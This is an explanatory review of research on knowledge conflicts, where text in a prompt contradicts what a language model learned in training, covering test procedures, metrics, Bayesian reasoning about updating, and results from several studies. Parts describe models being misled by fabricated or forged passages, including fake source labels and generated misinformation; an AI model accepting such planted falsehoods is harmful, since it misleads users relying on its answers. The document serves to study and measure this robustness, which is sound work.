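# Evidence versus Bare Assertion When a Text Contradicts What a Language Model Knows

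## What a knowledge conflict is and how it is tested

A large language model learns many facts while being trained to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and it can later answer questions about those facts without consulting a document. Researchers call this *parametric knowledge*, after the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A model can also draw on its *context*, the text in the prompt alongside the question, such as a document, the output of a search tool, or a message from the user. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the context contradicts the parametric knowledge.

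A model whose training data stop in 2025 will say that Argentina, the 2022 winner, holds the men's football World Cup. But Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses this as an example of a fact that goes out of date. If someone pastes a report of that final into the prompt, the report conflicts with what the model learned in training, and the model should switch its answer to Spain. A hoax report of a made-up match would create the same kind of conflict, but then the model should stay with Argentina.

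*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) formally defined the problem. Some later authors also use the term "knowledge conflict" for two passages that contradict each other, or for a model that gives different answers to rewordings of one question. They call a conflict between a text and what the model learned in training a "context-memory conflict".

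Knowledge conflicts matter in practice because many assistants now search the web or open a user's files before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In May 2024 Google's search summaries advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day, based on a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article. Pham Van and Tran (2026) claim in *Don't Pick a Winner* that the underlying model "knew better", which is plausible, but they did not test it. Search results can also contradict each other. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, cite a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google return conflicting evidence, and Pham Van and Tran cite a newer figure of 57% of web queries.

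A user's own files may be newer than the model's training data, so the danger with them is often that the model trusts its memory over the text. Liu and Roth describe a model that still names Andy Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services when the text in its prompt correctly names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024. In a similar example from *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), a model answers that Argentina has won two World Cups, although the context lists wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022.

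### One contrary answer in four forms

A text can give a model the same contrary answer in very different ways. The table shows examples for the World Cup question, with wording made up for illustration.

| Form | Text placed before the question |
|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Spain holds the men's World Cup. |
| Substituted passage | Spain holds the men's World Cup. With Lionel Messi as captain, Spain beat France on penalties in Qatar in December 2022, and crowds filled the streets of Buenos Aires. |
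| Generated passage | Spain holds the men's World Cup. The team came through the 2026 tournament in North America and beat Argentina in the final, which gave Spain a second title to add to the one from 2010. |
| Passage with reasons and sources | Spain holds the men's World Cup. A country keeps the title only until the next final, so Argentina's win in 2022 stopped counting in July 2026. FIFA's match record and the news agencies' reports both list Spain as the winner. |

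A bare assertion gives the model the contrary answer and nothing else. A passage made by swapping one name for another also contains evidence against its new claim. In the table's second row, the captain, the date and the city all still fit Argentina. Published tests have the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues turned a passage about Germany into one in which the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917, and Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, quote a test passage in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. A model that keeps its answer after reading such a passage may have noticed the mismatch or ignored the text altogether, and its answer alone doesn't show which. The first studies relied on name swaps, which is a large part of why they disagreed with later ones.

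To avoid the mismatch, Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write the whole passage from scratch. One passage makes Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the French government's official website, the royal palace and the city's museums. It is false throughout but internally consistent. It also shows that the last two rows of the table overlap in practice, since a model writing a persuasive passage tends to add reasons and invented sources unprompted. Researchers call any such supporting text *counter-evidence*, whether the answer it supports is true or false.

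The forms differ in length as well as in support. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-sentence assertion with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the probability of the contrary answer rose on all 31 models they tried, by 1 to 57 percentage points. But on some of those models, placing an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the assertion and the question had a comparable effect. So comparing a sentence with a paragraph does not by itself isolate the effect of the reasons in the paragraph.

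### The standard procedure

Most experiments follow the same steps. The researchers ask questions with no document in the prompt and keep the ones the model answers firmly. They then put a text that contradicts the model's answer in front of each question, ask again, and count the answers that changed.

In the version by Xie and colleagues, the model first answers from training alone and writes out the background that supports its answer. They drop questions it answers with "Unknown" but keep the ones it gets wrong, because a wrong answer is part of parametric knowledge too. On PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works, ChatGPT answered 44.6% correctly and 44.4% incorrectly, so a text that contradicted it had a fair chance of being true. Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage in the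 prompt.

The check for firmness is needed because a model cannot abandon an answer it never had. Fouilhé and colleagues found that some small models almost never kept their own answer on questions about who wrote a book. The same models got none of those questions right without a contradicting text, so the text had nothing to override and the result did not show openness to it. Models above a modest size recalled at least 85% of world capitals, so a switch on those questions did mean that the text had overridden the model's own answer.

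Researchers test firmness in several ways. Xie and colleagues give the model the background text it wrote and ask the question again. On PopQA, 2.3% to 16.6% of answers changed, depending on the model, and they discarded those questions. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, use a stricter test. They credit a model with an answer only if it gives that answer under every rewording of the question and also rejects the rival answer. They argue that a single yes-or-no question is not enough because models tend to agree with whatever position the question presents. Other researchers grade answers instead of filtering them, using the fact's popularity or the probability the model assigns to its answer. Both measures estimate *prior strength*, how firmly the model holds its original answer.

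Filtering leaves each model with its own set of questions. Of the 14,267 PopQA questions, 7,947 passed all of Xie and colleagues' checks for ChatGPT, but only 3,787 did for Vicuna-33B, an open model. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) reports a similar spread with real documents: on TriviaQA, a trivia set, document and model conflicted on 33% of the questions for Llama2-7B but on 15% for the stronger Mixtral-8x7B. When two models switch at different rates, part of the gap may come from the difference in questions.

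Xie and colleagues create the contradicting text by replacing the model's answer with another of the same type, such as one person for another, and asking ChatGPT to write a passage supporting the new answer. A program that tests whether one text follows from another then confirms that the passage supports that answer. They checked 200 of the program's results by hand and found 99% correct.

The tester then asks the question again, this time with a contradicting text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) uses very simple prompts: the bare question in one session, and in a fresh session a one-sentence contradiction such as "The director of [this film] is [someone else]", followed by the same question. The second session is fresh because an earlier answer left in the conversation would become part of the context. A program then searches each reply for the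 two names and marks whether the model followed the text, held to its own answer or did neither. Xie and colleagues instead offer the model a choice between its own answer, the contrary answer and "Uncertain", because a free reply can contain both answers and leave the scorer to guess. Neither format removes the influence of wording. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, rephrasing the question was enough to shift some models' reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more.

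### Two measures

The *following rate* is the share of conflict questions on which the model gives the answer found in the context. The *memorization ratio*, which Longpre and colleagues introduced, leaves out every reply that matches neither answer:

memorization ratio = answers kept from memory / (answers kept from memory + answers taken from the context)

Suppose a model faces 100 conflict questions, keeps its own answer on 30, switches on 60 and is uncertain on 10. Its following rate is 60% and its memorization ratio is 30/90, or 33%. A second model that keeps its answer on 5, switches on 10 and is uncertain on 85 has the same memorization ratio, 5/15, but a following rate of only 10%.

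*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six models documents in which the answer had been altered. On questions that the models had answered correctly without a document, GPT-3.5 took the false answer 62.6% of the time and Llama-3 took it 52.9% of the time. Yet their memorization ratios are almost equal, at 27% and 28%, because Llama-3 gave neither answer far more often than GPT-3.5 did. A careful study therefore also reports how often a model gives neither answer, as *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) does with a separate ratio for "unknown" replies.

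### Four cases

Both measures count switches, regardless of whether they improve the answer. That depends on whether the model was right to begin with and whether the text is true.

| | The text is true | The text is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right unaided | No conflict: both sources give the same answer | A switch loses a correct answer |
| The model is wrong unaided | A switch corrects an error | Neither source has the right answer, so the best reply expresses doubt |

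Experimenters learn little from the top-left case, where the text agrees with what the model knows. In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) note that a model which reads "Bigos is a stew" and then answers "a stew" may have used the text or remembered the dish. They avoid this by asking about an invented food, Zorg. Researchers need a contradiction to see which source the answer came from. Even then, a single rate of how often the model follows the text combines useful corrections with false claims it accepted.

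Suppose a test has 100 true texts and 100 false ones, all of which contradict the model being tested. One model follows 90 of the true texts and 30 of the false ones, while another follows 60 of each. Both have a following rate of 60%, but only the first distinguishes true texts from false ones.

Wu and colleagues built their test to expose this difference. Its 1,294 questions, on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, include cases where only the model is right and cases where only the document is. When only the document was right, GPT-4o adopted its answer 90.3% of the time and Claude Opus 90.1%. When only the model was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's false answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. A test with only true documents would not have shown this gap. Wu and colleagues note that using only false documents would also be a flaw, because a model could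 get a perfect score by ignoring every document.

Other researchers make the same split under other names. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026), a study of questions about public companies, uses a correction rate for answers that go from wrong to right and a misleading rate for those that go from right to wrong under a false text. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024), GPT-4o-mini with one baseline method answered 96.0% of questions correctly when the text was true and 12.5% when it was false, an average of 54.3%. The model had scored 80.7% without any text, so it did much worse with an even mix of true and false texts than with none.

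What counts as a good result also depends on what the user wants. Longpre and colleagues were testing whether a system reads the document it receives, so they counted it as a failure when a model kept its original answer, even though the passages were deliberately false. That is the right standard for a question like "What does this contract give as the delivery date?" Wu and colleagues wanted the true answer, so they scored the same behavior as a success. The four cases apply to questions about the world.

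Even there, only the experimenter, who has the answer key, can tell which column of the table a case belongs in. A model has only the text and its training, which is why *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) judges a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct.

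## When a change of answer is justified

How much a text should change a model's confidence in a claim depends on how confident the model already was and on how much more often such a text appears when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities given new evidence, combines the two.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose only two answers are possible, A and B. The odds of B are the probability of B divided by the probability of A. When a text supporting B arrives, the rule is:

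odds of B after the text = odds of B before the text × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = probability of seeing this text if B is true / probability of seeing it if A is true

A text that would turn up equally often either way has a ratio of 1 and should change nothing.

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 95% and answer B 5%, so the odds of B are 1 to 19. If a text merely asserts B, the likelihood ratio might be 2, since people assert true things somewhat more often than false ones. The odds of B rise to 2 to 19, a probability of about 10%, so the model should be a little less sure of A but still answer A. If the text is instead a documented passage with a ratio of 40, the odds rise to 40 to 19, a probability of about 68%, and the model should switch to B. These ratios are invented for illustration.

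| Text in favor of B | B before | Likelihood ratio | B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 5% | 2 | about 10% |
| Documented passage | 5% | 40 | about 68% |
| The same passage, where false ones are almost as easy to produce | 5% | 1.5 | about 7% |
| Bare assertion, to a model that was unsure | 40% | 2 | about 57% |

The documented passage has a ratio of 40 if, for example, such a passage turns up 60% of the time when B is true and only 1.5% of the time when B is false, because few people go to the trouble of documenting a falsehood. If anyone can have a language model write the passage in seconds, it might turn up 40% of the time when B is false, and the ratio would drop to 60/40, or 1.5. The same passage would then support B less than the bare assertion did.

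The last row shows the effect of prior strength. A text makes B the more likely answer only if its ratio exceeds the odds against B, which are 19 for a model that starts with A at 95% and 1.5 for one that starts with A at 60%. Changing an answer because of a single sentence may therefore be reasonable on an obscure question, but it would be a mistake on the capital of France.

### When fluent text counts as evidence

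Fluency is evidence of truth only if false texts are less fluent than true ones. That was probably a fair assumption when a person had to write every false document. It's a poor one now that a language model can write them fluently, as ChatGPT did with the passage that calls Néma a French capital.

Sources cited inside a text have the same weakness. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) formalizes this point. If a user could have typed a message labeled as calculator output, the model can't determine its source from the message alone, and whoever writes it gains all the extra trust that the model gives to calculators. Kawada and Kellis propose a check outside the text, such as a cryptographic code that the writer can't forge.

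A reason that the model can check for itself can justify doubting its earlier answer. The World Cup passage with reasons included the reason that a country keeps the title only until the next final. This is true whoever wrote the passage, so it gives a model cause to doubt an answer from 2022. It doesn't show that Spain won, though, and the model still has to rely on the writer for that.

A source's track record can also turn its bare assertion into strong evidence, if the model has good grounds for knowing that record. Kawada and Kellis write out the ratio for a source of known reliability. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time on questions with ten possible answers, and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong ones. It names B 80% of the time when B is true and about 2.2% of the time when A is true, a ratio of 36. If half of its errors are one popular mistake, and B is that mistake,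 it names B 10% of the time when A is true, and the ratio falls to 8. If B had a 5% probability beforehand, the source's assertion would raise it to 65% in the first case and 30% in the second.

Repeating a claim adds evidence only when the sources are independent. Two independent assertions, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 4, but an assertion and its copy still have a ratio of 2. Models don't fully follow this rule. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that repeated evidence swayed models' answers, though less so when the prompt already contained one document on each side.

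Applying Bayes' rule with the wrong likelihood ratios can be worse than not applying it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a memory system that stores conflicting claims and weighs them with Bayes' rule. When the system treated every source as equally reliable, it scored 67.1, below the 73.5 of a system that kept only the latest claim. When it used reliabilities that matched each source's actual trustworthiness, it scored 100.

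### Judging by the support or by the truth

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* evaluates an update by the support available at the time, as Bayes' rule does. It argues that good evidence sometimes points to a false answer and an unsupported guess is sometimes true. Grading the model by the outcome would mean blaming it for lacking information it could not have had.

A user who asks a question wants the truth, though, and may not care how reasonable an error was. In the documented passage example, a model that switches to B will be wrong 32% of the time, even though the update is justified, while a model that stays with A will be wrong 68% of the time. Over many questions, a user who cares only about truth does best with a model that gives the better-supported answer. The two standards can therefore give different results for a single answer, but they lead to the same habit of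 updating.

That agreement holds only if the model's confidence and its ratios are accurate. If forged passages are common and the model still assigns each one a ratio of 40, it will give B a probability of 68% when the correct figure is 7%. It is better to count the model's background knowledge as part of the support for a switch, including the knowledge that convincing documentation is now easy to produce. If only the passage in front of the model counted, every well-made fake would justify a switch.

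The same applies to checks that a model can do itself. Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge a proposed answer, and separately to solve the problem with that answer in the prompt. On logic puzzles, models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid answers that they had correctly rejected when judging them. The models were able to detect these errors, so adopting the answers was unjustified by either standard.

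Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, hold that a model should move its answer further for a reliable source and when the claim would bring it closer to the truth, and should not move it at all if it was right to begin with. Most of the 299 American language model users they surveyed agreed with all three principles. The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told each model that a named news site had given some figure, and asked again. Over nearly 670,000 trials, models that began with a wrong figure moved toward the truth in 21.3% of all trials and away from it in 22.1%. In another 8.2%, models abandoned a correct figure.

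Those results show that models are easy to mislead, but it is harder to tell from them whether the models used bad judgment. The experimenters varied the reliability of the source and the accuracy of the claim independently, so a reputable site was no more likely to be right than a disreputable one. Trusting the reputable site was sensible, but it would not have made a model more accurate. No model can follow the third principle directly either, because it doesn't know which of its answers are correct. A model that is right but only 60% sure should sometimes change its answer. Models also made better updates on the datasets where their own first answers were more accurate, as one would expect from Bayes' rule, since a model with little idea of the true figure has little to test a claim against.

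Outcomes still have a practical advantage, because an experimenter can look up the truth but can rarely know the likelihood ratio of a passage. The sensible use of them is to average over a mix of true and false texts like the one that users will meet. Kawada and Kellis give a formula for how reliable a source must be before it helps a given model:

break-even reliability = (accuracy alone − accuracy with false texts) / (accuracy with true texts − accuracy with false texts)

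The accuracies in *To Trust or Not to Trust?* imply that GPT-4o-mini did better with a text than without one only if more than about 82% of the texts were true. A reader who applied Bayes' rule with accurate likelihood ratios would never, on average, do worse with a text than without one.

### Tests against Bayesian expectations

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether models' confidence moves as Bayes' rule requires. They did not try to fix the size of the right update, only its direction. Evidence for an answer should raise confidence in it, evidence against should lower it, and irrelevant text should leave it alone. They put questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from SciQ (school science), TriviaQA and GSM8K (school mathematics), and recorded how often the answer was right and how confident the model said it was. Each question came either with no text or with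 one of six kinds:

- Golden evidence is the supporting passage that comes with the question in the dataset.
- Contradictory evidence is the golden passage followed by negated versions of half its sentences.
- Incomplete evidence is about half of the golden passage.
- Coincidental evidence reaches the right answer by a guess, a vague memory or faulty reasoning.
- Irrelevant evidence is the golden passage of another question.
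- Conflicting evidence replaces every sentence of the golden passage with one that contradicts it, which makes it the closest to a knowledge conflict.

The results on SciQ, in percent, were:

| Text before the question | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 67.0 | 92.5 | 73.0 |
| Golden | 94.3 | 84.1 | 98.6 | 91.5 |
| Contradictory | 94.5 | 84.7 | 97.7 | 90.5 |
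| Incomplete | 92.8 | 77.0 | 94.8 | 82.0 |
| Coincidental | 83.5 | 85.4 | 90.2 | 88.0 |
| Irrelevant | 71.4 | 53.0 | 86.1 | 70.0 |
| Conflicting | 82.7 | 57.2 | 87.5 | 67.5 |

Golden evidence raised confidence, as it should. Contradictory evidence raised it almost as much, so the negated sentences had very little effect compared with the true ones. Irrelevant evidence should have had no effect, but it lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 14 points. Much of that loss disappeared when the irrelevant passage came from a different field, such as a mathematics solution placed before a science question, which suggests that the models had treated the other science passages as relevant.

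The coincidental row is the most relevant to bare assertion. A text that reached the answer by guesswork raised GPT-3.5's accuracy as much as the golden passage did. Because the guess was always right, following it counts as a success when scoring is based on outcomes, but the model would presumably have followed a wrong guess too.

Conflicting evidence lowered accuracy, while stated confidence fell significantly only for GPT-4o. On the mathematics questions, GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 74.0% to 93.1% as its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. Kim and colleagues treat such results as a departure from Bayes' rule, but their measure can't quite establish this because it records confidence in whatever answer the model gives, and that answer can change between conditions. A model that drops answer A and becomes sure of answer B after reading a strong case for B may be updating correctly. The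 study also used only 200 questions for GPT-4o, and both models are now old.

A newer test, Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), tracks one hypothesis throughout. It gave models an everyday scene and a guess about it, then a sentence that human annotators had marked as making the guess more or less likely. In all 15 setups, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the models' estimates moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of them, the shift was 2 to 9 points smaller when the prompt introduced the sentence with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something the model had learned. Discounting hearsay is right in principle, but Jhang makes no claim about whether the size of the discount was right, because nobody knows the true ratios. *BASIL* (2025), a Bayesian test of sycophancy, includes a related caution that some of the evidence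 generated for it may not make the intended answer more likely.

One way around this is to tell the model the ratio. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it which one an invented adviser had chosen and how accurate that adviser was. With two options, an adviser who is right 70% of the time has a ratio of 70/30, or 2.3. The model's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule when the adviser disagreed, and 1.095 times as far when the adviser agreed. Advice at 50% accuracy is no better than chance and should change nothing, yet the model switched more often than not whenever its initial confidence was below 77%. In those trials, the model could not see its first answer. When it could, it switched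 after opposing advice 39% of the time instead of 85%, although its own earlier answer was not new evidence.

Kawada and Kellis found a pattern that fits this. In nine models solving arithmetic problems, the model's original log-odds counted for only 0.20 to 0.65 of their proper weight once someone had proposed another answer. At a weight of 0.4, a model that began 95% sure would behave as if it had begun about 76% sure, and a bare assertion with a ratio of 2 would raise the probability of B to 38% instead of 10%.

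By contrast, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) found that models update too little. The study measured how probable each model found a remark such as "I prefer reading social observers" from a speaker whose favorite author was Jane Austen, and from one who preferred Shakespeare. It then checked whether the remark shifted the model's guess about the speaker's favorite author by as much as the ratio of those two probabilities implied. Larger models came closer, but all of them made only about 30% to 48% of the expected shift in log-odds. At 40%, a passage with a likelihood ratio of 40 would have the same effect as one with a ratio of about 4, and would raise the probability of B from 5% to 19% instead of 68%.

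The two sets of results may both be right. Kumaran and colleagues gave the model a rival answer outright, while Imran and colleagues gave it a clue from which it had to infer one. If this difference explains the results, models give too much weight to stated answers and too little to evidence they have to reason from, when they should do the opposite. But the models also differed, because Imran and colleagues tested only models that had not been trained to follow instructions and had no more than about 15 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same models.

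Neither test let the model reason before it answered, which may matter a good deal. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared models with an ideal Bayesian reader who saw the same evidence. Without reasoning, the models' beliefs were far from the ideal reader's after only a few pieces of evidence. When allowed to reason, every model improved substantially on a game of twenty questions.

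## Swapped names against coherent passages

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that question-answering models often kept an answer from their training when the passage they were given contradicted it. Two years later, Xie and colleagues found that newer models nearly always gave up their answer after reading a contrary passage. The two studies used different passages as well as different models, and Xie and colleagues argued that the passages explained the difference in results.

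### Names swapped in real passages

Longpre and colleagues mainly used Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, paired with Wikipedia passages that answer them. A program found the questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organization or place, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage. The table shows the four kinds of replacement, applied to a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven.

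| Kind of swap | Source of the replacement | Saint Peter becomes | Judged grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Another name for the same answer | Simon Peter | 86% |
| Popularity | An entity of the same type, chosen by its Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% |
| Corpus | Another answer of the same type from the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type | the United Nations | 16% |

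The researchers graded 80 to 100 passages of each kind. They first checked only whether the name fitted grammatically, and the unaltered passages scored 98%. They then marked the words in each passage that answered the question, and these matched the intended answer in 82% of corpus swaps and 91% of unaltered passages. A passage can pass both checks and still be absurd. Mary Quant, a fashion designer, fits grammatically into the sentence about the gates of heaven as well as Saint Peter does, and a reader can easily pick her out as the answer.

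Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, which they had trained further to answer Natural Questions from a retrieved passage. With corpus swaps, its memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from that training, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in it, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. So when T5 kept its original answer despite the passage, it was usually one that it had recently been trained to give. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, found a similar pattern with more realistic swaps, using alternative answers that other researchers had collected for the same questions.

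T5 could have a low ratio without following the passage. It rarely gave the swapped answer more than half the time, and it often gave a third answer instead. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of those third answers and found that the model had made up nearly half, which appeared nowhere in the passage.

Larger versions of T5 relied more on memory. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It was also high when the swap made no sense. When a name replaced a number or a date, T5 kept its original answer at least 83% of the time. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that a model may have good reason to doubt such a passage.

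They also tried to reduce the reliance on memory by adding passages with corpus swaps to the training set, enlarging it by 25%. The table gives T5's memorization ratio on swapped passages and its accuracy on unaltered ones, in percent, before and after the addition.

| Questions | Ratio before | Ratio after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the training set | 29.5 | 2.6 | 70.9 | 64.9 |
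| New, familiar answers | 27.1 | 1.9 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
| New, unfamiliar answers | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 40.0 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 9.3 | 0.6 | 21.4 | 25.8 |

This training made the model better at reading passages, and it helped most where memory was least useful. But the training rewarded the model for giving whatever answer the passage contained, and the swapped passages were false, so it would presumably make a model more vulnerable to misinformation.

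### Passages written from scratch

Xie and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, PaLM2, Qwen-7B, and two sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna. They used questions from PopQA and from StrategyQA, a dataset of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether an NBA game could be completed within the span of the Six-Day War. Each model answered without a document and wrote out the background to its answer. They kept a question only if a program confirmed that the passage on each side supported its answer, and the model repeated its answer after reading its own background text.

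On PopQA, Xie and colleagues used the true answer as the contrary answer if the model had been wrong, and a random answer of the same type if the model had been right. On StrategyQA, they reversed the model's answer. They then had ChatGPT write a passage supporting the contrary answer, allowing it to invent realistic content. For comparison, they also made substituted passages by swapping a name in the background text that the model had written for its own answer.

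With the substituted passages, the models tended to keep their answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. The larger versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna kept theirs more often than the smaller ones, as the larger versions of T5 had. With the generated passages, most models switched almost every time. When ChatGPT read two generated passages against its answer and none for it, its memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7%. The other models ranged from 1.7% for Vicuna-7B to 15.8% for PaLM2. Some models kept their answers more often on the reasoning questions, where Vicuna-7B's ratio reached 44.9%, but ChatGPT's was 2.6%.

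The models sometimes rejected fluent passages. Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer despite a generated passage that contradicted it. In 34 of them, the passage was ambiguous, it contradicted common sense, or the question gave away the answer. One passage was an argument that snow is black. Another described a cycling race, when the question was which sport was played at EuroBasket 1953.

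### One passage on each side

Xie and colleagues then gave the models passages that supported their original answers alongside the contrary ones. The first supporting passage was the background text the model had written itself. For larger sets, they added Wikipedia passages supporting the true answer and generated more text to even up the numbers. The table gives the memorization ratios on PopQA for four of the models, in percent.

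| Passages that support the model's answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-70B | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 21.6 | 49.5 |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 51.7 |
| 2 of 4 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 62.9 | 75.7 |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 72.9 | 87.7 |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 99.1 |

Models generally sided with the majority, but GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B kept their answer about half the time even when two of three passages opposed it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, a tendency to favor evidence that agrees with existing beliefs. (For one passage on each side, a separate table lists GPT-4's ratio as 61.9% instead of 65.4%.)

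The ratios don't establish such a bias. Under Bayes' rule, two equally strong passages on opposite sides cancel out, so a model should keep the answer it started with. With one passage on each side, the ratio should be close to 100%, not 50%, so ChatGPT, at 43.0%, was arguably too willing to switch. However, Xie and colleagues did not measure how strong the passages were, so the two sides may not have been equal.

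The supporting passage had an odder effect. It contained only what the model had just produced from memory, yet adding it to two contrary passages raised ChatGPT's ratio from 3.7% to 30.0% and GPT-4's from 8.9% to 50.3%. A model that gave its own knowledge full weight should not need to see it written down. The increase suggests that models compare the texts in the prompt with one another and give much less weight to what they remember.

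Memory did have some influence. With one passage on each side, the ratio was higher for questions about more popular subjects, and GPT-4 reached 80% on the most popular ones, as expected if models hold well-known facts more firmly.

Some models' answers depended heavily on the order of the passages, which shouldn't matter. On PopQA, Llama2-7B kept its answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second. PaLM2 also favored the last passage, with ratios of 38.6% and 72.2%. ChatGPT slightly favored the first passage, and GPT-4 barely changed. More recent work found the opposite of the Llama2-7B and PaLM2 pattern. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models consistently favored earlier evidence, and *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* found that models were less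 likely to change their answer when the confirming document came first.

### A passage against a bare answer

The main experiments by Xie and colleagues have no bare-assertion condition, but one in an appendix comes close. They tested ChatGPT on PopQA with one passage on each side, and replaced one of the two passages with just the answer it supported.

| What ChatGPT read | Kept its answer | Took the contrary answer | Uncertain |
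|---|---|---|---|
| A passage for each answer | 42.7% | 56.7% | 0.6% |
| A passage for its own answer, and the bare contrary answer | 79.9% | 18.8% | 1.3% |
| Its own answer stated barely, and a passage for the contrary answer | 43.9% | 54.9% | 1.2% |

Cutting the contrary passage down to a bare answer reduced the share of switches by two thirds. Cutting down the supporting passage made no real difference, which fits the idea that ChatGPT already knew the background and needed only the answer as a reminder.

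This is the most direct evidence in the study that support matters, but it has limits. The bare contrary answer was always paired with an opposing full passage, so the test can't show how often ChatGPT would follow a bare assertion on its own. The passage was also much longer than the bare answer, and Xie and colleagues found separately that ChatGPT tends to adopt whichever side is longer. An uninformative passage of the same length would have helped separate the effect of support from that of length.

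### How much coherence explains

Xie and colleagues say that models often follow generated passages because these are more coherent and convincing than passages with a swapped name. But the two kinds of passage differ in several other ways, so the comparison supports a narrower claim, that models resist passages with a swapped name.

Xie and colleagues made each substituted passage by changing one name in the model's own case for its answer, so nearly all of the passage still fitted the old answer. Generated passages avoid this mismatch, but they also add support, such as the government website in the Néma passage. If models resist swapped passages mainly because of this mismatch, a short, consistent text with no support should also persuade them. There is some evidence for this. Jeripity Venkata found that most models almost always followed a single contradicting sentence. In a test by Basmov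 and colleagues, Llama 2 and Mixtral had little trouble answering from one-sentence contexts with a swapped answer, though GPT-3.5 often failed.

The two kinds of passage also differed in how often they were true. The swapped names were random, so they were almost always wrong. The generated passages supported the right answer whenever the model had been wrong, which was the case for about half of ChatGPT's answers on PopQA before the checks. For example, one model gave Martin Ransohoff as the producer of *The Cardinal*, and the contrary passage correctly named Otto Preminger. Switching was the right response there, and it was probably easier too, since a model is often unsure of its wrong answers. Xie and colleagues don't separately report how often models followed true and false passages, so their figures don't show how often generated text misled a model that had been right.

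The instructions probably made the model follow both kinds of passage more often. When all the evidence was on one side, the prompt told the model to answer according to the given information and its own knowledge. When the evidence was mixed, it mentioned only the given information. A further experiment shows how strongly such an instruction can steer a model. After reading one irrelevant passage, ChatGPT chose its own earlier answer only 9.8% of the time, although nothing contradicted it, and chose "Uncertain" 72.0% of the time. The instruction cannot explain the gap between swapped and generated passages, because the prompt was the same for both, but a following rate near 100% partly reflects obedience to the prompt.

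### Generated against retrieved text

If coherence matters, models should also prefer generated passages to retrieved ones, which are often excerpts from longer articles. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Blinded by Generated Contexts* with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. For each question, they gave the model a search system's top-ranked Wikipedia passage and a background passage that a language model had written for that question. Only one of the two led to the right answer. The researchers kept the average lengths of the two kinds of passage within 3% of each other and randomized their order.

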